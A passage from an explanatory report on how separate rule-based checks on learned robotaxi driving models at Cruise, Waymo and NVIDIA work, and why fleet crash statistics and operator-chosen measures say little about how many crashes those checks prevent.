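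This case alone cannot show whether pulling over after a crash does more harm than good, because that also depends on how often pulling over keeps a taxi from being hit by other traffic. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), in which the US road-safety regulator closed its investigation, counts five collisions with pedestrians among 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts that Cruise had identified, but it does not count crashes that the rule prevented. Cruise has since stopped operating, so its taxis will produce no more data.

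### Checks on learned driving plans

Waymo's driverless taxis also combine a learned model with a separate check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a neural network that generates the taxi's planned path and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies it. The paper does not specify what the layer checks or how much it relies on hand-written rules. The onboard software is based on a larger model that produces both the planned paths and signals for validating them. If the onboard version works the same way, one perception error could affect both the plan and the check.

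NVIDIA, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, is more explicit about rules. It describes the guardrails in its Halos safety system as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking. According to NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the system pairs its learned driving model, Alpamayo, with independent safety checks. These descriptions show that companies consider such designs workable, but not how many crashes the checks prevent.

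Waymo publishes a safety figure for its taxis as a whole, based on actual crashes on public roads. By December 2025 the taxis had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as for human drivers.

However, the figure compares Waymo taxis with human drivers, not with Waymo taxis that lack the validation layer. The sensors, the learned model and the training in simulation presumably all contribute to the result. The figure would be the same whether the layer had prevented hundreds of crashes or had never rejected a plan, so it provides almost no evidence about the layer's value.

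Removing the layer from half the taxis would answer the question, but it could endanger people and might take far too long. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues put the required level of safety at about one failure per 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. A hundred cars driving around the clock would take more than 11 years to reach 10 million hours, and would have about one failure in that time even at the higher of those failure rates. A useful comparison would need many failures in each group.

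Another difficulty is that operators usually choose the measures themselves. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the twelve acceptance criteria the company uses to decide whether a major change is ready for the road. These criteria may well be sensible, since Waymo knows its system best. But the choice of measure can matter a great deal, as with Amazon's soundness score, where the same test results gave 99.4% on one measure and 42.4% on another.

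Operators also control much of the evidence about their systems. The California DMV said that the day after the crash, Cruise showed it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video, though there may have been connection problems, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

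An operator could estimate the effect of a check without switching it off by recording every plan the check rejects and simulating what would have happened if the car had followed it. For the results to be convincing, outsiders would need access to the rejected plans and to the simulator's assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted. They would also need to see cases in which the check rejected a safe plan or, as with Cruise's taxi, the programmed response was more dangerous than staying still.
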